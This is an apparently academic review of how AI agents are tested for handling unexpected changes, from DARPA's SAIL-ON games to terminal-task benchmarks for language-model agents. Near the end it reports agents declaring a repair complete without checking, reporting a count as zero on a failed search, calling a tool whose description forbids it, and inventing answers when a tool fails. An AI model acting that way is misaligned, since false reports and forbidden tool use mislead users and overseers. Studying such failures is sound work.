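The programme aimed to develop scientific principles for measuring and describing novelty, create AI systems that act effectively in open worlds, and evaluate those systems in several domains. Holder and colleagues report that DARPA selected ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them. No team could do both. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty?* dates the programme's start to November 2019 and puts the initial funding for one evaluation team, from USC and Purdue University, at $1.2 million.

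Each evaluation team wrote a novelty generator, a program that inserts changes into a task. The interactive tasks were Monopoly, Angry Birds, CartPole, Minecraft and the shooting game ViZDoom. The perceptual tasks were recognising images and activities. Holder and colleagues consider the two groups fundamentally different. An agent playing a game can try something and see what happens, but an agent that classifies images learns about a new class only if someone supplies feedback, such as labels for some of the new images.

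A government team built a military simulation as the final test. Chadwick and colleagues describe its basic scenario, in which an agent controls a fighter jet that must destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two missile launchers. The evaluators then increase the missiles' range. An agent that doesn't notice the change keeps losing aircraft. The agent scores 1 for destroying the target, 0.5 for aborting the mission and 0 for failing, so, unlike in Monopoly, it gets some credit for stopping when it cannot finish safely.

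The demands on agents grew over three phases. The first covered only new kinds, properties or representations of objects. The second added changes to other agents, their actions, relations and interactions. The third added changes to the environment, to other agents' goals and to events. By the end, every agent had to handle all eight types of change in three domains and in the military simulation. It also had to describe each change in a language that the agent and evaluation teams had agreed on.

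### One trial in Monopoly

The Monopoly evaluators built a simulator called GNOME, which Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe. One of its changes replaces the $200 that players collect for passing Go with a wealth tax. A trial of 100 games might run as follows:

1. Before the trial, the agent's designers prepare it for ordinary Monopoly. The evaluators also prepare a baseline agent, a competent player with no mechanism for novelty.
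2. The trial opens with ordinary games, and the evaluators record how often each agent wins.
3. At game 41, the evaluators introduce the tax without telling the agent, and keep it until game 100.
4. An agent that predicts its cash after each move can notice that it has lost money at Go. It reports a change and starts to keep cash in reserve. The baseline agent goes on spending as if $200 were coming.
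5. The evaluators compare the agent's results after the change with those of the baseline agent. They repeat the trial with different changes, starting at different games.

If the agent reports a change before game 41, the trial counts as a false alarm. The agent must react as soon as the change appears and cannot go offline to retrain. In a later evaluation, the evaluators hid the changes from the agent's designers, and the designers hid their methods from the evaluators.

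### Winning without noticing

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni et al., 2021) contains the best-documented early results. Its agent played against three baseline agents, and independent evaluators compared it with the other teams' agents. In the table, "classes" means new kinds of things, such as a new type of property. "Attributes" means new values, such as a different rent, and "layout" means that properties moved or joined other colour sets. A change counts as detected only if the agent raised no false alarm before it.

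| Change | Detected by the agent | Detected by the best rival | Games won by the agent | Games won by the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| Classes, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| Classes, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Classes, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Attributes, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attributes, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attributes, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
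| Layout, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
| Layout, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Layout, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

The agent did best almost everywhere, but on the hard class changes it won fewer games than its best rival. It detected 48% of these changes and won 29% of its games, little more than the 25% that four equal players would each win. No rival detected more than 24% of the changes, but one won 43% of its games.

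The agent failed to detect two-thirds of the hard layout changes, yet it won more often with them than in ordinary Monopoly. This is probably because it chose moves by scoring each possible next position with a formula that used the current rents, prices and board positions, many of which it read directly from the game. Such a formula can adjust to a rearranged board even if the agent never reports a change.

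Nobody on the agent's team could explain the poor result on hard class changes, because the evaluators had not revealed what those changes were.

A team with several of the same members did much better two years later. Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, report an outside evaluation of their agent with more than 60 hidden changes to actions, interactions and relations, and at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. The agent raised no false alarms and detected every change except 20% of the hard relation changes. Its scores imply an average win rate of about 89% before the changes and 88% after them, compared with 65% for the baseline agent.

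The agent missed only changes that it never encountered. For example, one rule applied only to a player who owned all the green properties. These are expensive, so the agent might never own them all during the trial, and missing the rule would not harm it until it did.

In their own tests, Thai and colleagues also ran the agent with its novelty mechanism switched off. It won 68% to 76% of games on average, depending on the type of change, compared with 82% to 90% with the mechanism on. The mechanism helped, but most of the agent's success came from its skill at ordinary Monopoly.

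### People and agents in Angry Birds

In Monopoly, an agent can often win with its old strategy despite a change. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) uses Angry Birds levels in which the old solution fails and the player must deal with the change to pass. It applies eight changes, one of each SAIL-ON type, to five physical situations such as rolling and falling. The study tested 11 agents and 47 people, none of them experienced players.

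People correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, usually in the first level that contained it. The agent that detected it most often did so in about 45% of trials and took about eight levels. This comparison somewhat favours the people, who had fewer chances to raise a false alarm because they played at most four ordinary levels before the change, while the agents played up to 40.

The next table gives the share of levels passed, counting only the second half of the changed levels. "Best agent" is whichever agent did best on that change.

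| Type | Change | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new colour | 95% | 80% |
| Agents | A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 73% |
| Actions | An existing updraught gets stronger | 78% | 63% |
| Interactions | Round wooden blocks become magnetic | 69% | 75% |
| Relations | The slingshot is on the right instead of the left | 97% | 0% |
| Environment | Gravity pulls upwards | 92% | 3% |
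| Goals | The updraught pushes down instead of up | 78% | 54% |
| Events | A storm starts after the first bird dies | 76% | 29% |

These figures understate the gap between people and agents, because people had four changed levels while the agents had 40, and the evaluators told the learning agents when the change arrived. Even on magnetic blocks, the only change where agents passed more levels than people, the agents had not reached the human score after four levels.

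The failures with the slingshot and with gravity came from a program that Gamage and colleagues supplied. It calculates where to release a bird to hit a target, but works only under normal conditions. The two most adaptable agents could learn to choose different targets, but they still relied on this program for every shot. None of the agents that used it could correct it. When gravity pulled upwards, an agent that fired at random got the best score, 3%.

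These tests used agents from 2023 and earlier, mostly hand-written strategies and small neural networks, so they show little about what AI can do in late 2026. Holder and colleagues' 2025 statement that humans were still superior is based on the same testbed.

### What the organisers learned

Holder and colleagues conclude that an agent's reaction to a change does not depend directly on detecting it accurately. Agents achieved good results through a mixture of adaptation and resilience, and some coped without adapting because their methods did not rely on the details that had changed. An agent with limited time therefore has to balance looking for changes against doing its task.

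The Monopoly results support this, but NovPhy includes levels where the old solution no longer works, and there an agent cannot succeed by being resilient. For a few combinations of change and situation, people who took longer to notice the change also adapted less well. For the stronger updraught in the simplest situation, noticing made no difference because players only had to adjust their aim slightly. A later testbed, *NovelGym* (2024), helps separate resilience from adaptation by measuring performance immediately after the change and again once the agent has had time to adapt.

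Holder and colleagues also found that characterising a novelty did not significantly help an agent adapt to it. This seems to conflict with work on model repair, where an agent must find out what changed before it can correct its predictions. The explanation may be that the programme asked for descriptions based on its eight types of novelty. "The environment has changed" correctly describes a change in gravity, but an agent aiming a slingshot needs to know the strength and direction of the new gravity.

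A third finding was that nobody could measure in advance how difficult a task would be. The evaluators labelled changes easy, medium or hard, but in the Monopoly table the agent won more games when the layout changes were labelled harder. The labels often reflect only the size of the change. In an example Chadwick and colleagues give for the military simulation, the average missile range is 50 km at the easy level, 55 km at medium and 60 km at hard. All three would be equally easy for an agent that never flies within 70 km of a launcher.

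Changes of the same kind can also differ greatly in their effects. Kejriwal and Thomas give the example of Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties in Monopoly, which form a colour set. A player must own a whole set before building on any of it. If the evaluators recolour both properties lime green, the game is practically unchanged. If they recolour only Boardwalk, each property becomes its own set, and a player who owns either can build on it immediately.

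*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way towards predicting difficulty. It divides a domain's complexity into an intrinsic part, which exists whatever agent is present, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent's goals, planning and skills. It distinguishes both from difficulty, the challenge posed by a particular novelty. It also describes an earlier proposal to measure complexity by the length of the shortest description of an agent that reaches a given level of performance. The paper identifies what a measure should include, but Holder and colleagues were still calling for a way to predict difficulty in 2025. Without one, a high score may mean that the agent was good or that the hidden changes happened to be easy for it.

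### Whether a generator can produce the unanticipated

Every hidden change came from a program that someone had written. GNOME supports hundreds of changes and can combine them, but they are all changes to a board game. Boult and colleagues object to catalogues of novelty because a known set of worlds with a known set of transformations is still closed, and the same objection applies here. DARPA tried to reduce the problem by preferring generators with unpredictable output to ones that pick from a long prepared list.

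Holder and colleagues accept that a task is truly open-world only if nobody has thought of it yet, even to simulate it. The programme had the narrower aim of testing agents on changes unknown to both the agent and its designer. Testing each agent in several domains also made it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of one simulator.

The narrower aim is worthwhile, but it limits what a good score means. If an agent handles 60 changes drawn at random from a generator without failing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 5% for further changes from the same generator. The test sets no limit on a hospital robot's failure rate on wet floors if the generator cannot produce them.

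The designers also knew a good deal about the tests. All the teams worked together on the list of types, and the evaluation teams had to give the agent teams software and documentation. In the Monopoly evaluations, the designers knew that each trial would contain exactly one change and that it would last until the end. An agent can therefore stop looking for changes once it has found one. The trial format thus introduced its own closed-world assumption, which can fail in a hospital, where a door may jam while the floor is wet and the floor will later dry.

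*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes a very different kind of test, which uses a few tasks, often needs human help, and relies on methods such as reading the agent's logs. It does not depend on a generator, but according to the essay, each evaluation has a sample size of one and is hard to reproduce. SAIL-ON's evaluators could run the same change hundreds of times and compare the results with a baseline.

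### Secrecy and the case for stricter tests

Holder and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the changes makes results hard for peer reviewers to verify, but they consider the secrecy essential. DARPA's plan partly addressed this problem, since the government team was to validate the agents independently in every phase. Evaluators can also publish their changes afterwards, as Gamage and colleagues did with their levels and the program that generates them. Later designers can then prepare for those changes, so evaluators have to write new ones for any further hidden test.

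Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (2024), draw on this experience to propose three levels of open-world learning. As Cohen explains in *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, a "weak" system detects unexpected events, a "semi-strong" one can also characterise them, and a "strong" one adapts to them in real time. The levels are useful as a list of abilities, but SAIL-ON's results are evidence against assuming that each level depends on the ones below it. Several agents kept winning after changes they had not detected, so an agent can do well on the task that defines the top level while failing at detection, which defines the bottom one.

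Kejriwal wants people other than the builders to test every such system, using tests the builders have not seen, much as medicine uses blind trials. Kejriwal considers DARPA's practice neither widespread nor strict enough, and argues that conferences, reviewers and funding agencies should require such testing. The case for separating builders from evaluators is strong, because builders may fit a system to a familiar benchmark without realising it. But the results are harder to generalise than those of a drug trial, because a trial can recruit the kind of patients who will later take the drug, whereas nobody can draw a representative sample of the surprises an agent will meet.

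Kejriwal and colleagues also argue that an open-world system should be "antifragile", meaning that, like the immune system, it gets better at handling adverse events as it experiences them. The trials in Monopoly and NovPhy could not measure this because each contained a single change, and in NovPhy the agents returned to their initial state before the next trial. To test for antifragility, evaluators would have to put an agent through a series of different changes, let it keep what it learned from each, and check whether it handled the later ones better.

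## Scoring detection delay and recovery

A SAIL-ON trial records when the agent reported a change and how well it did on each task instance. Evaluators score the two separately because the programme found that an agent can do well after a change it never detected.

### The SAIL-ON scores on ten trials

In the final definitions, given by Holder and colleagues, a trial is correctly detected if the agent reports a change after it happens and never before. A trial is a false positive if the agent reports a change before it happens. In the remaining trials, the agent misses the change. The detection delay is the number of instances between the change and the report, averaged over the correctly detected trials.

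Two further scores compare the agent with the baseline agent. If P is average performance, such as the share of games won, then

reaction = P(agent, after) / P(baseline, before)

improvement = P(agent, after) / (P(agent, after) + P(baseline, after)).

A reaction of 1 means the agent does as well after the change as the baseline did before it. An improvement of 0.5 means the agent and the baseline do equally well after the change. Each score has an overall version and an initial version, which covers the first 10% of instances after the change. Improvement also has an asymptotic version, which covers the last 10%.

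Suppose an agent plays ten trials, each with 60 games after the change. It correctly detects the change in seven trials, after 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6 games. It raises false alarms in two trials and misses the change in one. The baseline wins 80% of games before the change and a steady 30% after it. The agent wins 60% of games after the change, with 35% in the first six games and 72% in the last six.

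| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly detected trials | 7/10 | 0.70 |
| False-positive trials | 2/10 | 0.20 |
| Detection delay | 28/7 | 4 games |
| Overall reaction | 0.60/0.80 | 0.75 |
| Initial reaction | 0.35/0.80 | 0.44 |
| Overall improvement | 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30) | 0.67 |
| Initial improvement | 0.35/(0.35 + 0.30) | 0.54 |
| Asymptotic improvement | 0.72/(0.72 + 0.30) | 0.71 |

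The agent starts barely ahead of the baseline and then recovers most of the lost ground.

### Why accuracy, precision and recall fail

Pinto, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, reject accuracy, precision and recall as scores for change detection because the games come in a fixed order, with a single switch from ordinary to changed. These scores treat detection as a classification task in which the agent labels each game "ordinary" or "changed". Accuracy is the share of labels that are right, precision is the share of "changed" labels that are right, and recall is the share of changed games that the agent labels "changed".

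Suppose a trial has 10 ordinary games followed by 100 changed ones. One agent reports a change in the first game and keeps reporting it in every later game. Its accuracy and precision are both 100/110, or 91%, and its recall is 100%, although it has detected nothing. A second agent reports the change only after 20 changed games have passed. Its accuracy is only 82% and its recall 80%. The first agent's accuracy would fall to 9% for the same behaviour if the trial had 100 ordinary games and 10 changed ones.

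Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal numbers of ordinary and changed games by averaging the success rates on each. But it gives 0.5 to an agent that always reports a change and to one that never does, and Pinto and colleagues think both deserve zero. Precision is undefined in a trial where the agent reports no change. None of these scores directly measures how long the agent took to detect a change.

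Pinto and colleagues ran 50 trials of Angry Birds for each of 18 changes and found the same problems. One agent had 93% accuracy and 99% precision on a change for which it raised a false alarm in 16% of trials. On another change, it had 19% accuracy but did not correctly detect the change in any trial. A second agent had a lower accuracy, 14%, on a change that it detected correctly in 54% of trials with no false alarms.

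### Delays that leave out the misses

The average delay of four games in the worked example omits the trial in which the agent did not notice the novelty in 60 games. If that trial counts as a delay of 60, the average rises from 4 games over seven trials to 11 over eight. Even this is too low, because the agent might never have noticed.

An agent can get a short delay by detecting only the obvious cases. In the tests by Gamage and colleagues, an agent called Pig Shooter, which always aims straight at a pig, had the shortest average delay of any program, about five levels. It also correctly detected novelty in the fewest trials, about 15%. When gravity pulled upwards, its delay was 2.5 levels, but it correctly detected the change in only about 1% of 200 trials.

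The share of correctly detected trials also needs a comparison with chance. Those trials had 1 to 40 ordinary levels, followed by 40 changed ones. If every number of ordinary levels is equally likely, a program that randomly reports a change with a 3% chance at each level gets 40% of trials right. The best program's 45% is little better, but its delay of about 8 levels is less than half the 17 expected by chance, so using both scores is a fairer way to judge the program than using either alone.

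Zollicoffer and colleagues measure detection delay from the first moment when the agent could have observed the change, and average it over all changed episodes. This is fairer to an agent that has not yet encountered the change, but evaluators have to know when the change became observable, which is easier in a simulator than in a real setting such as a hospital. They measure false alarms separately, in the unchanged environment.

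### Ratios that depend on the baseline

The improvement score approaches 1 as the baseline's performance approaches zero, even if the agent is poor. If the baseline wins 1% of games after a change and the agent wins 5%, the score is 0.83. The strategy program Datalab passed practically none of the levels with upward gravity. With Datalab as the baseline, even the random agent, which passed 3%, would score close to 1.

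The reaction score avoids this by using the baseline's performance before the change, but it then depends on how hard the change makes the task. Pinto and colleagues call a change a hazard if even the best agents must do worse after it, and a bonus if they can do better. If the baseline won 80% of games before a change and no agent could win more than 40% after it, a perfect agent would get a reaction score of only 0.5. After a bonus, an agent might score above 1 without adapting.

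The two scores can diverge widely. On one of the hazards, an agent had an asymptotic improvement of 0.74, yet over the whole changed period it scored only about 14% of what the baseline had scored before the change. The agent clearly beat the baseline, but these figures don't show whether it played badly or the levels had become nearly impossible. An estimate of the best achievable score, perhaps from an agent trained on the changed levels, would help settle that.

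Neither ratio includes the agent's own performance before the change. The agent in the worked example would get the same scores whether it had previously won 60% or 95% of its games, although in the second case its performance fell by over a third.

### One area or several points on the curve

Gamage and colleagues plot the share of trials in which the agent passed each changed level, and take the area under this success curve:

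AUS = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the share that passed the i-th changed level and n is the number of changed levels. An agent that adapts early gets a larger area than one that reaches the same level late. But an agent that passes 60% of levels throughout has the same area, 0.6, as one that fails the first 40% of levels and passes all the rest. A hospital might prefer the second robot if it could supervise the early failures, and the first if it could not.

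*NovelGym* keeps these features apart. It reports:

- the success rate before the change;
- the impact, which is that rate minus the success rate immediately after the change;
- the time to adapt, until performance meets a convergence criterion;
- the asymptote, which is the success rate at that point;
- the change in the average time the agent needs to complete the task.

In one test, a fence blocked access to the trees. An agent that combined planning and learning adapted in 66,400 steps and then succeeded 95% of the time. A learning agent with a curiosity reward reached 93% but took 854,400 steps, about 13 times as many. The final success rates are close partly because both agents trained until they met a criterion, so the time to adapt is the more informative measure.

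Like the detection delay, the time to adapt is sometimes missing, because an agent that never converges has no value for it. It can also be an artefact of the test. When the change was a chest full of useful materials, the learning agents' success rate hardly fell, so the experimenters trained them for a fixed 24,000 steps, and the results table lists that period as their time to adapt. The formula for the last measure subtracts the time after the change from the time before, so a shortcut should give a positive number, but the table marks lower numbers as better.

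### Rare disasters

All these scores are averages. Suppose one robot is 10 minutes late on each of 100 deliveries, while another has a collision on one delivery and is on time for the other 99. If a collision again counts as 1,000 minutes of delay, both robots average 10 minutes of delay per delivery.

A tail measure distinguishes them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends conditional value-at-risk for safety-critical tasks,

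CVaR_ρ(L) = E[L | L ≥ q_ρ(L)],

where L is the loss in a run and q_ρ(L) is the level that a share ρ of losses fall below. With ρ = 0.95, this is the average loss in the worst 5% of runs. It is 10 minutes for the first robot and 200 for the second.

Averaging over the worst tenth of levels adds little if evaluators record only success or failure. If an agent fails 5% of levels, half of its worst tenth are failures, and if it fails 4%, two-fifths are. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that in such cases the tail average moves exactly with the ordinary average. To learn more from the tail, evaluators have to grade how bad each failure was.

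An agent's average return in its worst episodes can hide how often it fails catastrophically, so evaluations should report both. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) tested agents that defend a simulated computer network, and counted an episode as catastrophic if the average alert level exceeded 8. Among the agents trained without cost constraints, the one with the best average return in its worst 10% of episodes had catastrophes in 3.5% of episodes, compared with 1% for an agent with a lower worst-10% average. An agent trained to limit its operating costs had a much lower worst-10% average than either, but no catastrophes in its test.

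Estimating either figure takes many runs. If a robot has a collision on one trip in 1,000, a test of 100 trips has a 90% chance of including none. Evaluators can choose situations that are likely to cause failures and then correct for that choice, but *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that producing many severe failures may be dangerous. It instead scores how close an agent comes to failure on a few tasks and uses those scores to forecast the worst case over many tasks. The forecast can be too low, so near misses are useful evidence of collision risk but a poor substitute for counting actual collisions.

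### Credit for stopping

In the military scenario, an agent scores 0.5 for aborting if the target survives and the agent loses no aircraft and keeps within the time limit. Because the score depends only on the outcome, an agent that turns back on every mission, with or without a change, also gets 0.5. Chadwick and colleagues nevertheless treat this score as showing that the agent detected the change accurately and understood enough to justify aborting.

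The size of the credit for aborting also determines how much risk an agent should take. If a win earns 1, a loss 0 and an abort s, an agent that maximises its average score should attempt the mission when its chance of winning is above s. If s is 0.5, the agent should attempt a mission with a 51% chance of success. A hospital that accepted no more than one collision in 1,000 deliveries would have to set s to 0.999, and a robot that never moved would then score 0.999 on every delivery.

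Changing the scale to −999 for a collision, 0 for stopping and 1 for a delivery keeps the same incentives and gives the motionless robot a score of 0. But shifting the scale also changes the reaction and improvement scores, because they are ratios and depend on where zero is. On the military scale, an agent that always aborts has an improvement score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0) = 1 against a baseline that always loses its aircraft. If the three outcomes score −1, 0 and 1 instead, the same agent's improvement score is 0/(0 − 1) = 0.

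It is better to report stops separately. Stops before the change measure needless caution. For stops after the change, evaluators can replay the mission in simulation to estimate what would have happened if the agent had continued. Stopping was justified if continuing would probably have ended badly, whatever the agent believed about the cause.

### What to report together

For the ten trials in the worked example, a useful report would contain the following:

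| Report | In the worked example |
|---|---|
| The outcome of every trial, with a margin of error | 7 correct, 2 false alarms, 1 missed; the 95% interval for correct detection is 35% to 93% |
| Every delay, including the misses | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and more than 60 games |
| Both agents' raw performance before, just after and long after the change | Baseline: 80%, 30%, 30%. Agent: not given, 35%, 72% |
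| The worst results and the number of disasters | Not given; a lost game has no degrees of severity |
| Stops before and after the change | None possible |

Readers can calculate the ratios from the raw figures, but not the reverse. The interval is wide because there were only ten trials, and it applies only to changes like those tested.

Reports should also give their formulas, because the same name can have several meanings. Pinto and colleagues define reaction as the agent's share of a sum, which would make the overall reaction here 0.60/(0.80 + 0.60) = 0.43 instead of 0.75. They count novelty reported in the first changed game as a delay of 0, while Gamage and colleagues count it as 1. Balloch and colleagues define resilience in NovGrid as how far an unadapted agent beats a random one after the change, but Balloch's later thesis defines it as how far the agent's performance falls, which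 makes a high value bad instead of good.

### What a safety case would need

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) requires a safety case (an assurance case about safety) to cover what happens when a system leaves the conditions it was designed for. The developer has to show that the system recognises the boundary of those conditions when it approaches from inside, crosses it outwards, approaches from outside and comes back in. SAIL-ON's scores cover only the outward crossing, so a robot that detected a wet floor at once but never noticed that the floor had dried would lose no marks for detection.

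The developer must also show that the system does not recognise the boundary too early or too late, and does not switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside". Measuring delay in task instances is too coarse for this, because a robot that reports a change during the first changed delivery achieves the best possible result but may already have hit someone on that delivery. If the system responds by handing control to a person, the delay has to include the handover. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that a driver can take around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over from an autonomous system.

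The argument must then include a strategy for minimising risk outside the design conditions and evidence that the system follows it. A high reaction score is weak evidence that it does, because an agent can win most of its games by taking risks that a hospital would forbid.

Test scores also don't measure how often changes happen, since every SAIL-ON trial contains one. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020), on the UL 4600 standard for self-driving cars, recommends measuring during operation how often surprises occur, how often the system falls back on a safe mode, and how often that mode works. If a dangerous surprise occurs every 1,000 hours, a safe mode that works 99% of the time fails about once in 100,000 hours, while one that works 90% of the time fails about once in 10,000.

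Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that developers can analyse only the outside conditions they can imagine, so a record of surprises is one of the few sources of evidence about the rest. If surprises arrive at a constant rate and none is recorded in 1,000 hours, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about three per 1,000 hours. This limit holds only if someone is looking for surprises, including those that do no immediate harm, such as an object whose label keeps changing.

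## Hidden assumptions in language-model agents

A designer can list many of a BDI agent's assumptions by reading its belief base and planning domain. An agent built on a language model usually has neither. It reads an instruction in ordinary English, issues a command, reads the output and issues the next command. If it saves a file in /workspace, it assumes that the directory exists, that it has permission to write there and that the disk has room. Nobody declared these assumptions, and the agent may never mention them in its reasoning.

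A language-model agent has few gaps in its vocabulary. The hospital robot has no term for a wet floor, but a language model can describe wet floors, read-only directories and expired passwords, and suggest what to do about each. If it fails when one of these turns up, it probably either did not notice the change or did not revise its plan. Tests from 2026 suggest that both happen. A weak model may notice a change that causes a visible error as often as a strong one does, but still fail to revise its plan. Even a strong model may miss a change that causes no visible error.

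### Breaking one assumption in a task that works

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, describe AGNI, a program that finds the assumptions behind a successful run and breaks one of them. It works on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands into a computer to repair a program, for example, or summarise log files. Each task has an instruction, an environment of files, tools and settings, and a grader that checks the result. AGNI works as follows:

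1. Have a capable model attempt the task eight times, and keep the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. Have a model read the attempts and list what they relied on that the instruction did not promise.
3. Propose changes to the environment that would each make one of these assumptions false.
4. Build the changed environment and write a solution adapted to it.
5. Check that the adapted solution passes and the original solution fails.
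6. Have the capable model attempt the changed task eight times. Keep the task only if at least one attempt succeeds, every successful attempt deals with the change, and no attempt cheats.

In one example, a successful run writes its output to /workspace. AGNI then makes that directory read-only, so the original commands fail. The task is still solvable, because a solution that first restores write access and then runs the same commands passes. The agent under test gets the original instruction with no hint of the change, and has to work out from a failed command why it cannot save the file. This is an assumption violation because a language model can already describe a read-only directory.

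AGNI lists assumptions based on the agent's behaviour instead of relying on a designer's list, which suits an agent whose assumptions depend on how it happens to solve the task. But GPT-5.5 plays every role in AGNI, including listing the assumptions. The list is therefore unlikely to include an assumption that GPT-5.5 treats as given, just as a designer's list omits whatever the designer cannot imagine.

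### What seven models lost

Let P be the share of attempts that succeed. Singh and colleagues measure it on the original tasks, on the changed tasks, and on the changed tasks when the instruction discloses the change without explaining how to deal with it. They then define

adaptation gap = P(original) − P(changed)

recovery fraction = (P(disclosed) − P(changed)) / (P(original) − P(changed)).

If a model passes 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the changed tasks without disclosure and 81% of the changed tasks with disclosure, its adaptation gap is 30 points and its recovery fraction is 21/30, or 0.7.

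The table gives success rates before and after the change, as published by Singh and colleagues (September 2026). The three sets contain 140, 118 and 87 pairs of tasks.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 88.8% → 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% | 65.0% → 39.5% | 75.9% → 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% | 83.6% → 58.3% | 73.8% → 61.4% |
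| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% → 74.2% | 70.2% → 49.3% | 66.0% → 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% → 29.4% | 52.7% → 17.6% | 28.0% → 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% → 35.5% | 48.3% → 16.6% | 40.0% → 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% → 23.6% | 32.4% → 10.3% | 21.1% → 6.9% |
| Average | 84.1% → 53.4% | 63.6% → 37.6% | 56.2% → 39.8% |

Every model scored lower on the modified tasks in every set, and a model's score on the original tasks did not reliably predict the size of the drop. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but 13 points lower on the modified ones.

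Comparing losses in points can mislead when models start from different scores. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 lost 14 points and GPT-5.4-mini lost 29, but Mistral-Large-3 lost a larger share of its successes, two-thirds compared with less than two-fifths.

The comparison may also treat GPT-5.5 differently from the other models. AGNI's changes target GPT-5.5's habits, which puts GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage, but AGNI also discards any change that GPT-5.5 fails to handle in eight attempts, which helps it. The changes mattered to the other models too. Each model used the altered component in at least 90% of its attempts on the changed tasks, and few attempts succeeded by avoiding it.

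On Endless Terminals, telling agents about the change at the start recovered 71.7% of the loss on average, and between 59% and 82% for individual models. Most of the difficulty therefore came from having to discover the change during the task. Disclosure also spares agents from having to abandon a plan, so the recovered loss may not all come from failures to notice the change. The remaining 28% of the loss occurred even when agents knew what had changed.

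### From an error message to a new plan

Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the attempts on Endless Terminals. GPT-5.5 recognised that something was wrong in 81% of attempts, and Grok-4.20 did in 80%. GPT-5.5 then identified the cause in 79% and successfully revised its strategy in 78%, compared with 55% and 47% for Grok-4.20.

In 41% of its attempts, Grok-4.20 at least once repeated an approach that had just failed, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. After repeating an approach once, Grok-4.20 tried it again 45% of the time. It passed 64% of the time when it identified the cause of the failure before revising its strategy, but only 20% of the time when it revised without doing so. Part of that difference may arise because causes that are easy to identify are also easy to fix.

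Two attempts by GPT-OSS-120B show that vocabulary was not the obstacle. The task was to repair pip, the program that installs Python packages. AGNI had added a setting that stopped pip from searching for packages, so in both attempts the model restored pip but then could not install anything. In one attempt it read the configuration, removed the setting and confirmed that an installation worked, while in the other it blamed the Python version without checking and declared the repair complete.

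Some changes produce no error. In another task, the agent had to count the lines containing ERROR, WARNING and INFO in a set of logs. AGNI had stored the logs in a different text encoding, so the usual search command found none of the words. GPT-5.5 treated the zeros as suspicious but repeated the search and reported that the words were absent. GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker model, inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and counted 4, 3 and 8 lines. GPT-5.5 had in effect used negation as failure by taking its failure to find the words as proof that there were none.

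Agents can also ignore something useful that they have seen. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of three sets of tasks. On Terminal-Bench, agents saw the solution in 79% to 81% of attempts but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, agents read in over 90% of attempts that a command would return the complete solution, but used the command in fewer than 7%.

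A model-based review of the agents' reasoning found no case in which an agent rejected the solution file because it suspected a trap or a form of cheating, though such suspicion might have been reasonable. The reasoning typically did not mention the solution. When Engländer and colleagues put the solution in the prompt instead, agents used it and succeeded much more often, which resembles the effect of disclosure in AGNI. More reasoning also helped. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B used the solution in 11% of attempts at low reasoning effort and 37% at high effort. These tests, from April 2026, used models that were already behind the best available.

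### Changed tools and impossible tasks

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes in July 2026, in a setting they call OpenAgent. They trained one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two ways. Supervised training had it imitate successful runs, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct answers. They then changed one part of the task at a time:

| What changed | Example | Result |
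|---|---|---|
| Queries | The user leaves out details or buries the request in irrelevant text | Both versions got worse |
| Tools | A familiar tool now has a description that forbids its use | The supervised version often called it anyway; the other resisted better |
| Tools | Tool A used to come before tool B, and now needs B's output | Both versions kept to the old order and did much worse |
| Observations | A tool replies that it is obsolete and names a replacement | The supervised version carried on as if the call had worked; the other switched |
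| Observations | A necessary tool fails and there is no alternative | Both versions usually invented an answer |

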